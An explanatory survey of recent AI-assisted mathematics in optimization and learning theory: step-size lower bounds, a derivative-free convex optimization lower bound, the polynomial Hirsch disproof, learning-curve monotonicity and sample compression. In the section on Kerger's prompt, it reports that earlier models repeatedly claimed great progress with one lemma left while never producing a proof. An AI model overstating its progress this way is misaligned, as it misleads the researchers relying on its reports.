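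f(x_N) − f* ≤ 4(1 − √(μ/L))^{2N}(f(x₀) − f*).

If μ is a hundredth of L, each additional step lowers this bound by 19 percent. Lean checked this theorem too.

Kim and colleagues give no success rate for AutoOPT, so it is hard to know how many other problems it would have solved as easily. They say it can't yet handle stochastic methods, which use noisy gradients, or second-order methods, which also use curvature.

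### How fast preset step sizes can be

Performance estimation also helped researchers discover that varying the step size can accelerate plain gradient descent without momentum. Altschuler and Parrilo's silver schedule is a list of step sizes fixed in advance. For seven steps, in units of 1/L, it is √2, 2, √2, 3.41, √2, 2, √2. The long step in the middle can increase the function's value, but over n steps the gap to the minimum value shrinks like n^(−1.2716) instead of 1/n. Until the summer of 2026, the only general lower bound for schedules designed for a known number of steps was of order n^(−2), which also applies to Nesterov's method, so a better schedule might have achieved that rate.

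A language model helped to rule this out. In August, Ma and Chen (2026) proved in *A lower bound for stepsize-based acceleration of gradient descent* that for every list of nonnegative step sizes, some function leaves a gap of at least about n^(−1.932). GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the proof under their guidance. On September 4, Ye and Liu (2026) strengthened the bound to n^(−1.6342) and extended it to negative step sizes in *Improved Gradient Descent Lower Bounds Beyond Nesterov*.

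Both proofs construct a function on which the given list of steps performs badly. Short steps make slow progress on a long, even slope, and long steps overshoot where the function curves. Ma and Chen select some of the long steps and build a function on which each selected step takes the run to the start of a new slope, in a new dimension. The final gap is then at least a product in which each factor depends on neighboring long steps. Ma and Chen summarize the long steps in a single quantity, while Ye and Liu estimate the factors one by one, which gives a tighter bound.

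Ye and Liu developed this improvement over several rounds with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. They describe the model's initial proof as disorganized and hard to follow, and they worked through the calculation and rewrote the proof. They then noticed that the idea should also work for negative step sizes and for schedules that must perform well whenever the user stops, and they used the model again to help prove this.

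Within days, on September 8, Ye and Liu (2026) superseded the new bound for nonnegative step sizes. They proved in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* that no schedule of such step sizes can have a better exponent than the silver schedule. In November, Jeong and Hong (2026) settled the remaining cases in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*, proving that no list of preset step sizes, positive or negative, beats the silver rate by more than a constant factor.

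## Minimizing a convex function from its values alone: a lower bound proved in one session

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved a lower bound on how many times a deterministic algorithm must evaluate a convex function to find its minimum without using gradients, answering a question open since 1996. The bound covers every deterministic algorithm of this kind, whereas the lower bounds at the silver rate cover only gradient descent with preset step sizes. Phillip Kerger, who teaches operations research at UC Berkeley, gave the model the problem in a prompt of about ten pages. He presents the proof in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) and credits the model with solving the problem.

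The function is convex on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and 1-Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most the distance moved. The oracle returns only the exact value at each queried point, and the algorithm may use unlimited time and memory. Counting only the queries is reasonable when each value comes from a physical experiment or a slow simulation.

### How many values replace a gradient

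If the algorithm can query gradients, the problem takes about d queries. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so no point on the uphill side of a queried point can have a lower value, and the algorithm can discard that side. A query near the center of the remaining region removes a large fraction of it. Halving the region's width in every direction divides its volume by 2^d, which takes about d such cuts.

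An algorithm that can't query gradients can estimate the gradient at a point from d + 1 function values, one at the point itself and one a short distance away along each coordinate. Making about d cuts this way takes about d² queries. Corners in the function can make these estimates inaccurate. Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, address this by choosing the point at random, because a convex Lipschitz function is close to linear on almost every small enough ball.

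An older deterministic method, from Protasov's *Algorithms for approximate calculation of the minimum of a convex function* (1996), reduced the number of queries from about d⁷ to about d², ignoring logarithms. According to Lee and colleagues, each round computes the convex hull, the centroid and the John ellipsoid (the largest ellipsoid that fits inside) of a set that the algorithm maintains. These steps take a lot of computation but no queries.

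The best lower bound was still about d queries. It came from the version of the problem where the algorithm also receives gradients, since an algorithm that receives only values can't do better. For a function of a thousand variables, the number of queries needed could have been anywhere from roughly a thousand to roughly a million. Nobody had ruled out that values alone are as good as gradients.

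### Why nobody could simply count numbers

A single exact value of a function can reveal several numbers. Suppose an algorithm knows that the function is linear in three variables and that each coefficient has a single decimal digit. If the function is 0.4x + 0.7y + 0.2z, a query at (0.1, 0.01, 0.001) returns 0.0472, and the algorithm can read off all three coefficients. So although a gradient consists of d numbers and a value is only one, that difference alone doesn't prove that an algorithm needs d times as many queries when it sees only values. As *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) points out, one exact value may hold infinitely many bits, so counting bits can't give the lower bound.

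A lower bound has to hold against tricks like this too. The standard tool is an adversary, an imaginary opponent who answers the queries without choosing a function in advance. At the end, some convex 1-Lipschitz function must match all the answers. If two such functions match and their minima are far apart, the algorithm fails, because it returns the same point for both functions and that point can't be close to both minima.

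### The adversary in four dimensions

The functions in Kerger's paper are maxima of d/2 linear pieces. For d = 4 there are two pieces, and with the coordinates written as (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), the function is

f = max(x₁/2 + p₁z₁ + q₁z₂, x₂/2 + p₂z₁ + q₂z₂).

The algorithm is given this formula but not the four numbers p₁, q₁, p₂ and q₂. Its only information about them is that each pair (p, q) lies in a disc of radius 0.1 around zero (the discs in the proof are much smaller). Minimizing the maximum requires keeping both pieces low at once, so the position of the minimum depends on both pairs.

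Suppose the algorithm makes these three queries:

| Query | Answer | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.07 | p₁ = 0.07 | p₂ ≤ 0.07 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.07 | q₁ ≤ 0.07 | q₂ = 0.07 |
| (0, 0, 0, −1) | 0.05 | q₁ = −0.05 | nothing new |

Each answer is the larger of two numbers, one from each piece. The adversary chooses which piece the answer comes from, and this fixes one number in that piece. The other piece only has to stay at or below the answer, so the adversary gives a high answer to restrict it as little as possible. The first answer excludes only about 9 percent of the second disc.

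After three queries, p₂ can still be anywhere between −0.07 and 0.07. If it is 0.07, the minimum is at about (−0.70, −0.69, −0.19, −0.03). If it is −0.07, the minimum is at about (−0.71, −0.70, 0.00, −0.03). All three answers are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them.

Any algorithm needs at least four queries to determine the four unknown numbers. Whatever point it queries, the adversary can answer so that the algorithm learns only one equation about one pair. The digit trick fails because the pair (p, q) can be any point in the disc, and one equation still leaves a whole line segment of possible pairs.

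In d dimensions there are d/2 pieces with d/2 hidden numbers each, or d²/4 in total. Each query fixes at most one of them, so a deterministic algorithm needs at least d²/4 queries to be sure of the exact minimum. The second factor of d comes from the lack of gradients. With gradients, d/2 queries would be enough, because the gradient at a point where one piece is the largest contains all of that piece's hidden numbers.

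### From the exact minimum to an approximate one

In practice an algorithm only has to get close to the minimum. If the adversary keeps one number free but that number can vary only slightly, the two minima are nearly the same, and one answer can be close to both. The adversary in the proof therefore also keeps track of volume.

For each piece, it keeps track of the set of hidden numbers that still fit all the answers. For each query, it finds the level that only the top 1/(2d) of each set would exceed, and selects the piece with the highest level. It answers with that level or slightly more, chosen so that the selected piece keeps a large slice of its set. Every other piece loses at most a fraction 1/(2d) of its set. The selected piece's set loses one dimension, and its volume shrinks by a factor that can grow like a power of d, which is why the final bound is d²/log d instead of d².

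After a small multiple of d²/log d queries, at least half of the sets still have most of their dimensions and a large volume. By Urysohn's inequality, a convex body is at least as wide, on average over all directions, as a ball of the same volume, so many of the sets are wide in one common direction. Pushing all of these pieces to one end of their sets gives one function, and pushing them to the other end gives a second. The two functions have minimum points more than 1/600 apart, and any single output misses the minimum value of one of them by more than 10⁻⁷/√d.

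The constants in this argument are poor. For large d, the proof gives a bound of d²/(800 ln(d + 1)), which exceeds d only when d is above about 7,000. The theorem describes how the number of function evaluations grows with dimension, but it doesn't help an engineer with 50 parameters estimate how many simulations to plan for.

### What was in the prompt

With Basu and Molinaro, Kerger had recently proved similar bounds for oracles that return a few bits about the gradient, and the three had noted that the case of exact values was open. By Kerger's account, work on that case had gone on intermittently for about a year, including sessions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The models' output repeatedly described great progress with only one lemma left to prove, but work on that lemma never produced a proof of the bound. In one session Kerger even told GPT-5.5 to use maxima of linear functions, without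 success.

Much of the July prompt is meant to prevent failures of this kind. It states the problem exactly, with the known bounds, and then lists results that do not count, including a lower bound of d^(3/2), a theorem about rounded or noisy values, and a proof that depends on an unproved lemma as hard as the original question. It also explains why a tempting shortcut may fail. Known theorems about algorithms with little memory would give an exponent of 5/4 if every answer could be stored in a few bits, but exact values may need more.

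The prompt then lists ten families of approaches and fourteen checks for any proposed lower bound, such as whether a single function produces all the adversary's answers. The model's instructions are to use up to 64 agents at a time, keep several incompatible approaches going, and assume that a complete solution can be found. It may answer only when a full proof has passed independent checks.

A person wrote only part of the long prompt. Kerger followed a workflow that OpenAI had published with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about graphs. By Kerger's account, GPT-5.6 Sol combined OpenAI's prompt with related papers and Kerger's earlier ideas, and contributed much of the material from the list of excluded results onwards.

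The mathematical hints are harder to discount. The prompt suggests using an adversary and maxima of many linear functions, and the proof uses both. But they are two items in a long list that also covers topology, communication problems and faster algorithms. The prompt doesn't contain the main parts of the proof, which are the formula for the hard functions, the rule for answering queries and the idea of a separate set for each piece. Kerger's statement that the model solved the problem therefore seems fair. It is less clear whether the better model or the better prompt led to the success, since both changed between the failed sessions and the successful one.

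### Two sessions and a partial check in Lean

In the first session, which took 148 minutes, the model proved that about d² queries are necessary for an accuracy of d⁻⁴, as the prompt had asked, with an argument that also works for d⁻³. Kerger then gave the model this proof with a similar prompt, and in another 230 minutes it extended the result to an accuracy of order 1/√d. This theorem is stronger because it shows that even a much rougher answer requires about d² queries. Kerger says the work took no more than 15 hours of model time in total, including checks and help with Lean, on a $200-a-month subscription.

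The Lean proof covers the lower bound from the first session. Kerger checked the stronger version by hand because it relies on Urysohn's inequality, and Lean's libraries lack much of the convex geometry behind that inequality. In the same month, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general theorem by a different method in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. Their theorem implies a bound of the same order at the same accuracy, which independently supports the stronger version.

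### How specialists place the result

Kerger does not think the proof introduced fundamentally new techniques. In this kind of work, the hard part is often finding the right functions and the right adversary, and much of the rest follows from existing convex geometry. The answer was also expected, and Kerger would have been extremely surprised if values alone had turned out to be as good as gradients.

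Zhang and colleagues note that the result covers only deterministic algorithms and only high accuracy. An adversary who adapts to each query doesn't work against an algorithm that makes random choices, so they instead draw the hidden numbers at random in advance and bound how much the algorithm can learn from the answers on average. They prove that reaching accuracy ε requires at least d² or d/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Since their work was independent, the question would probably not have stayed open much longer without Kerger's session.

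Kerger's paper left open whether a similar bound holds for smooth functions, which have no corners to hide information in. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues proved that it does, even for quadratic functions and randomized algorithms, in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2026). A quadratic in d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, and that many well-chosen function values always determine it (5,151 values for d = 100). When high accuracy is required, no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

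Santosh Vempala, a coauthor of the 2017 method, worked on a related problem in which the algorithm knows the function but not the region, and can only query whether a given point is inside. Vempala (2026), in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*, describes Kerger's result as an AI proof that nearly matches Protasov's upper bound, but notes that it does not settle the problem with an unknown region. Vempala proves a lower bound of about d² queries for that problem, which also holds for randomized algorithms. The bound confirms what Lee and colleagues suspected in 2017, that their conversions between types of oracle were close to optimal. It also shows that quantum computers have an advantage on this problem, since known quantum algorithms solve it with about d queries.

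## Linear programming: a strongly polynomial algorithm and long paths on polyhedra

In linear programming, the algorithm is given a linear function and a region consisting of all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Its only work is arithmetic, whereas an algorithm that can only query values or test whether a point is inside a region has to use its queries to learn about the function or the region. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published answers to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One answer is a new kind of algorithm for linear programs, and the other is a proof that moving along the edges of the region can take extremely long.

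### A linear program in two variables

Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake a day. A tray of bread earns 3 and a tray of cake earns 2. The bakery can sell at most 3 trays of each, and the oven has room for 4 trays in total. The bakery wants to maximize 3x + 2y subject to x ≤ 3, y ≤ 3, x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The points (x, y) that satisfy these five inequalities form a pentagon.

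| Corner (x, y) | Earnings |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 9 |
| (3, 1) | 11 |
| (1, 3) | 9 |
| (0, 3) | 6 |

All plans that earn the same amount lie on a straight line. As this line moves towards higher earnings, it last touches the pentagon at a corner or along a whole side, which has a corner at each end. So some corner is always optimal, and in this example it is (3, 1).

With d variables and n inequalities, the region is a polyhedron in d dimensions with up to n flat sides, or facets. A bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. Comparing all the corners becomes impractical as d grows, because a cube in d dimensions has 2d facets but 2^d corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner until no neighboring corner is better. In the bakery example, it can go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 1).

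### Why the number of digits matters

An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons it makes is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, no matter how many digits the numbers have. Intermediate results must also stay reasonably short, because otherwise an algorithm could pack a long computation into a few operations on enormous numbers. Solving d linear equations by elimination takes about d³ operations whether the coefficients have two digits or two thousand. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor is not strongly polynomial, because its input is always two numbers but longer numbers can require more divisions.

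Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but only in the weak sense. As Huiberts explains, the bound on the number of operations grows with the number of bits in the input. The method works by cuts, like gradient methods for general convex functions. When the input numbers are longer, two corners can be closer in objective value, and separating them takes more cuts.

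If bread earned 1.000001 and cake earned 1, the corners (3, 1) and (1, 3) would earn 4.000003 and 4.000001. A method whose error starts at 4 and halves each round would need about 21 rounds to tell them apart, and each additional zero after the decimal point in bread's earnings would add three or four more.

Interior-point methods have the same weakness. They follow a curve through the inside of the region towards the optimum, and they too are guaranteed to reduce the error by some proportion in each round. The standard version uses a logarithmic barrier to stay away from the boundary. In 2018 Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues constructed programs with 2r variables and 3r + 1 constraints on which this version takes on the order of 2^r rounds, so a sharper analysis could not have removed its weakness.

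The simplex method compares corners exactly, so the extra zeros don't affect it. It can be slow because it may pass through many corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a squashed d-dimensional cube on which the method visits all 2^d corners if it uses Dantzig's rule to choose each edge, although opposite corners of a cube are only d edges apart. Researchers have since found bad examples for nearly every rule they have studied closely.

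Strongly polynomial algorithms existed for special cases. Éva Tardos found one in 1986 for programs whose constraints have small coefficients, as in many network problems. *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex* (Kafer, 2025) presented one for programs whose corners have only 0 and 1 as coordinates. The question of whether such an algorithm exists for all linear programs was the ninth on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics.

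### How far apart two corners can be

An example that makes the simplex method slow under one rule may be easy under another. But if every path between two corners is long, no rule can help, because the method might have to start at one and finish at the other. The diameter of a polyhedron is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. For the pentagon, it is 2.

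In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked Dantzig whether the diameter is always at most n − d. This bound is 3 for the pentagon and d for the d-dimensional cube. Klee and David Walkup found a counterexample for unbounded polyhedra in 1967, as Ziegler (2012) recounts in a history of the question. According to *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (2026), Hirsch's bound holds in up to three dimensions, and for polytopes with n − d at most 6. Francisco Santos disproved it for polytopes in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010), with a polytope in 43 dimensions that has 86 facets and a diameter of at least 44.

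One counterexample yields infinitely many, because the product of two polytopes is also a polytope, just as the product of two line segments is a square. Each corner of the product is a pair of corners, one from each polytope, and moving along an edge changes only one of them, so the diameters add, as do the dimensions and the numbers of facets. The product of k copies of Santos's polytope has dimension 43k, 86k facets and diameter at least 44k. It exceeds Hirsch's bound by the same proportion as the original, about 2 percent if the original's diameter is 44. Later examples exceed the bound by about 5 percent. *Diameter bounds for complexes that are close to flag* (2026), from the same month as OpenAI's disproof, still lists as open whether any diameter exceeds 1.05n.

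After 2010, researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the diameter is at most a fixed polynomial in n and d. The best general upper bounds were close to polynomial and derive from an argument that Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman published in 1992.

Take two corners, walk outward from each in all directions, and list the facets that each walk has touched. Once both lists contain more than half of the facets, they have a facet in common. The rest of the path can stay inside that facet, which has one dimension fewer. Before that point, each walk has touched at most half of the facets, and deleting the others would not shorten it. If Δ(d, n) is the largest possible diameter, this gives

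Δ(d, n) ≤ Δ(d − 1, n − 1) + 2Δ(d, n/2) + 2.

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a bound of about n^(log d + 2). The exponent grows slowly, from about 12 in a thousand dimensions to about 22 in a million, but no fixed exponent works for every dimension.

Another old bound, due to David Larman, is n·2^(d−3). It is better in low dimensions, and it implies that the dimension of any counterexample to the polynomial conjecture must grow faster than log n.

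Huiberts recalls that some specialists expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Black and Steiner (2026), in *Finding Short Paths On Simple Polytopes*, proved that computing the diameter is NP-hard even for simple polytopes, those in which exactly d facets meet at each corner. Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, showed that coherent paths, which run along the outline of the polytope's shadow on a plane, cannot provide a polynomial bound. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have had to use other paths.

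### The disproof

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. For any fixed power of n, there are polytopes with n facets whose diameter exceeds that power. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, states the theorem for simple d-dimensional polytopes with 2d facets, the same number as a d-dimensional cube.

OpenAI's theorem is stronger than the disproof required. Suppose a single step can go from a corner to any other corner of the same s-dimensional face. With s = 1 the faces are edges, and the largest distance between two corners is the ordinary diameter. With s = 10, one step can join any two of the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional cube. Huiberts reports that the distances are still superpolynomial when s grows with n, provided it grows more slowly than every positive power of n, as (log n)^100 does. So the simplex method would not benefit from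 solving a small linear program on a low-dimensional face at each step and jumping to the best corner there.

In this version of the theorem, the dimension d also grows more slowly than every power of n. It can't grow much more slowly than that, because by Larman's bound a dimension of order log n would allow only polynomial diameters. Kalai's version follows by repeating a construction from Klee and Walkup's work, which adds one dimension and one facet at a time and never reduces the diameter, until there are exactly twice as many facets as dimensions. The number of facets less than doubles, so the diameter is still superpolynomial in the number of facets.

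The polytopes are far too large for any computer. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest one as 10^(10^19), a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Huiberts got this figure by asking a language model, though the press has since reported it as Huiberts's own finding.

Huiberts had not looked at the proof either, and believed the result because Lean had checked it. That is a good reason here, because corners, edges and distances have short definitions. A strongly polynomial algorithm is harder to state formally, because the statement must also define an arithmetic operation and limit the length of the numbers. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has formalized key claims of both papers.

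### Why a fast algorithm can still exist

OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and solves every linear program in strongly polynomial time. This is consistent with the disproof, which shows that two corners of a polyhedron can be a superpolynomial number of edges apart, because a linear programming algorithm doesn't have to move along the edges.

A linear programming algorithm does not have to follow the edges of the polyhedron. A corner is the solution of d equations, one for each of d facets that meet there. Once an algorithm has identified which d of the n inequalities hold with equality at the optimum, it can compute the corner by elimination in about d³ operations, however many edges away it is. The hard part is identifying those inequalities, which an algorithm can do without visiting the corners in between. The disproof means that the new algorithm can't be a simplex method in the traditional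 sense, and the 2018 result rules out the standard interior-point method with a logarithmic barrier.

A theorem from February 2026 shows how much difference it makes to let a path leave the edges. In the bakery's pentagon, the corners (0, 3) and (3, 0) are two edges apart, by way of (0, 0). But a single move parallel to the side x + y = 4 crosses the interior from (0, 3) to (3, 0). This move is a circuit step. Such a step may go in any direction that an edge could have if one shifted the constraints without turning them, and it continues as far as it can without leaving the polyhedron.

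*Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) shows that for linear programs with m equations in nonnegative variables, a number of circuit steps of order m² log m is always enough to get from any corner to any other. Any linear program can be rewritten in this form. The bound does not depend on the number of variables or the number of digits. Proving a polynomial bound for circuits had been a prominent open problem in its own right, and Natura quotes earlier researchers who called the question of circuit diameters "the main open problem in this area".

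Natura proved the circuit version of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture nine months before an AI model disproved the edge version. Natura's theorem guarantees only that a short walk exists. An algorithm must also find one without knowing where the optimum is, so the theorem does not show that specialists were about to find a strongly polynomial algorithm.

### What Kalai and Huiberts make of the results

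In 2010, Kalai started Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Polymath10 began in 2015 and was about the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets. OpenAI settled both conjectures on the same day, and Kalai later learned of the linear programming results in an email from the mathematician Jesús De Loera. Kalai writes that he is especially happy about the progress on diameters.

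The release also contained a result on the Fourier transform. Kalai points out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in a class of two-player games that involve chance but no hidden information. The October release listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* had contained only quasi-polynomial algorithms for these games, whose exponents grow slowly with input size.

Huiberts found the strength of the disproof remarkable but was not surprised that it came. AI companies had been working their way through mathematics, and Huiberts felt they were bound to reach optimization eventually. Huiberts also writes that the results mark the end of an era.

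Less is known about how the model worked than in Kerger's case, where the prompt is public. Faisal reports that OpenAI did not disclose which model it used, the amount of computation, the instructions, or how far people steered the work. Specialists were also still at an early stage of understanding the proofs. Four days after the release, Kalai described emails among experts and an online seminar that De Loera was planning.

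Huiberts expects little effect on software. Real simplex programs round their numbers and use many tricks that the theory of diameters omits. One such trick is to shift the constraints slightly before starting, and Huiberts and coauthors had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. That work is part of a larger attempt to explain why the method is so fast in practice. In a March talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) described running-time guarantees whose assumptions come from the manuals of commercial and other software.

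The disproof establishes, Huiberts notes, that shifting the constraints can make the simplex method faster, since some linear programs require a superpolynomial number of steps without the shifts. However, the shifts can't be arbitrarily small. OpenAI's polytopes are simple, and a tiny shift of a simple polytope's facets moves its corners without changing which ones an edge connects. To shorten the paths, the shifts have to be large enough to remove some corners and create others, and the simplex method then solves a slightly different problem from the one it was given.

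## Learning theory: does more data always help?

In learning theory, an algorithm has only a sample of data and must make predictions about data it has not seen, whereas a linear program contains every number the algorithm needs. A learning curve plots a method's expected error against the number of data points in the sample. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, proved that for several standard methods the curve can rise at any sample size, although most people assume it can only fall.

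### How a learning curve can rise

One of their examples has only two kinds of data point, both with output 1. Nearly all points have input 0.1, but one in 100,000 has input 1. The method fits a line through the origin, y = hx, choosing the slope h that minimizes the total squared error on the sample. The common points need a slope of 10 and the rare ones a slope of 1, so no such line fits both.

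If the sample contains only common points, the method chooses h = 10 and predicts them perfectly. If it contains one rare point and m common ones, the slope drops, and the squared error on every common point is 0.81/(1 + 0.01m)². Averaging over all possible samples gives this learning curve:

| Data points | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.00088 |
| 100 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00088 |
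| 10,000 | 0.00082 |

Each additional data point makes it more likely that the sample contains a rare point, which pulls the line away from the common ones. In a small sample, a single rare point has a lot of influence because it is ten times as far from the origin as a common point. It takes about a hundred common points to match that influence, and beyond that the error falls. The method needs almost 10,000 data points to do as well as it did with one.

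This is compatible with the usual guarantees of learning theory, which are upper bounds on the error. The error can rise for a while and still stay below a falling upper bound.

### The question from 2019

In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) to what extent learning methods are monotone, meaning that one more data point never increases the expected error. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues partly answered this in *Monotone Learning* by showing how to convert learning methods into monotone ones. They left open which standard methods are monotone without conversion.

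The line in the example fails because its assumption is wrong. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, therefore asked whether more data always helps maximum likelihood when the assumption is right. Maximum likelihood is a century-old method that chooses, from a given family of distributions, the one that makes the observed data most probable. The assumption is right when the data come from that family. Viering and Loog knew of no result showing that more data always helps in this case.

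It was unclear whether more data always helps, even when fitting a Gaussian (the bell curve) with known mean and unknown variance. Loog and colleagues had proved that the variance estimate can get worse with more data if the data are not Gaussian.

### A Gaussian with unknown variance

Suppose the mean is 0. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is then the average of the squared data points. Let r be this estimate divided by the true variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse the fitted Gaussian predicts new data than the true one does, and here it equals

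½(1/r − 1 + ln r).

The divergence is 0 when the estimated variance equals the true variance (r = 1). It is 0.153 when the estimate is half the true variance, but only 0.097 when the estimate is double. It grows without limit as r approaches 0. With one or two data points, estimates close to 0 are common enough to make the expected divergence infinite.

For n ≥ 3, textbook formulas give the average of 1/r as n/(n − 2) and the average of ln r as ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The expected divergence is therefore

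½(2/(n − 2) + ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)).

| n | Expected divergence | Decrease from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0.451 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.162 | 0.065 |

A table can't prove that the curve falls forever, because a rise could begin at an n the table doesn't include. The fall isn't obvious from the formula either, because the term 2/(n − 2) shrinks as n grows, but ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) is negative and rises towards 0.

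A well-known shortcut also fails, because it needs the error to be a convex function of the average. The average of n + 1 numbers equals the mean of the n + 1 averages found by leaving out each number in turn. If the error is convex, its value at the full average is at most the mean of its values at the smaller averages, so an additional data point can't increase the expected error. But the divergence above is convex in r only for r below 2, and the estimate can be larger than that.

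Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, present a proof by a version of GPT-5.2 Pro that uses calculus instead. It replaces n by a real number x > 2 and shows that the expression in brackets has a negative derivative. That derivative is

½ψ₁(x/2) − 1/x − 2/(x − 2)²,

where ψ₁, the derivative of ψ, is the infinite sum

ψ₁(t) = 1/t² + 1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² + ...

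For k ≥ 1, the term 1/(t + k)² is smaller than 1/(t + k − 1) − 1/(t + k). When one adds up these differences, everything cancels except 1/t. So ψ₁(t) is less than 1/t² + 1/t, which is less than 1/(t − 1). Setting t = x/2, the derivative is less than

1/(x − 2) − 1/x − 2/(x − 2)² = −4/(x(x − 2)²),

which is always negative.

In d dimensions, the unknown is a d × d covariance matrix, and each d has its own curve. For d = 2, the expected divergence is infinite up to n = 3, then falls to 2.54, 1.15 and 0.71 at n = 4, 5 and 6. The proof for general d needs the average logarithm of the estimated matrix's determinant. Up to scaling, this determinant behaves like a product of d independent random variables, each a sum of squared Gaussians, so its logarithm splits into d terms like the one above. The bound on ψ₁ applies to each term, so the curve falls for all n > d + 1.

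### What GPT-5.2 Pro and its users did

The paper also proves that the curve falls when the mean is unknown, a case Loog and colleagues had been unable to analyze. The same holds for gamma distributions with known shape, which are often used to model waiting times. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence makes the convexity shortcut work after all, for a very broad class of models. Sellke and Yin think others have probably noticed this before.

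They also prove that, for the Gaussian and gamma cases, each data point helps less than the one before, as in the last column of the table. The learning curve is therefore convex, which is the property Barzilai and colleagues studied for gradient descent.

Sellke and Yin report that an unreleased prototype that could think for longer than GPT-5.2 Pro received the one-dimensional problem and returned a proof for every dimension. With that proof in its context, the public GPT-5.2 Pro derived most of the extensions. They then gave the public model the original question without the proof. It succeeded on the first attempt and reproduced the other main results after three short follow-up prompts, one of which was "what about reverse KL? do things work there?"

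Sellke and Yin supplied no proof ideas. They asked for more results, checked and edited the proofs, and wrote the introduction. They found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality in a bound on ψ₁, which did not affect the rest.

OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that outside specialists reviewed the proof. But it omits the prototype and reads as if the public model had solved the problem first. OpenAI also cautions that such models "are not independent researchers".

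There is good evidence that the model worked alone, since the follow-up prompts are printed in full and anyone can check the proofs. It is less clear that the problem was hard, because the one-dimensional proof takes half a page and uses only textbook facts. The question may have stayed open mainly because few people had worked on it. Sellke and Yin do not report how many other open problems they tried. It is still unknown whether maximum likelihood is monotone for well-specified models in general.

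### Sample compression

A result from November 2026 settles a much better-known question. Suppose a rule labels a million points in the plane, marking a point as positive if it lies inside a particular upright rectangle. It is enough to keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points, because the smallest upright rectangle containing these four points labels all million correctly.

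A sample compression scheme for a class of rules takes any sample labeled by a rule in the class and keeps only a few examples, possibly with a short string of bits. From these it reconstructs a rule that labels the entire sample correctly. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that any class with such a scheme of bounded size is learnable. They asked whether every learnable class has one.

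The VC dimension d measures learnability here. It is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line, which label everything to the right of some value as positive, d is 1. With two points, no threshold can make the left one positive and the right one negative.

In 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a number of examples proportional to d is always enough. In 2016 Moran and Yehudayoff proved the first bound that depended only on d, but it was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound to about d² log² d. This proves a weaker form of the conjecture, that a number of examples polynomial in d is enough. For d = 30, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from about a billion examples to about a thousand.

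Both proofs reconstruct a weighted vote among rules in the class. The 2016 scheme has to encode a list of voters that can be exponentially long in d. The new scheme uses a few unlabeled points to determine the voters. Rules that agree on all of these points form a cell, and the first rule in each cell, in an order fixed beforehand, gets a vote. For example, two points on a line divide the thresholds into three cells. In general, k points create at most about k^d cells, so a few points can specify very many voters.

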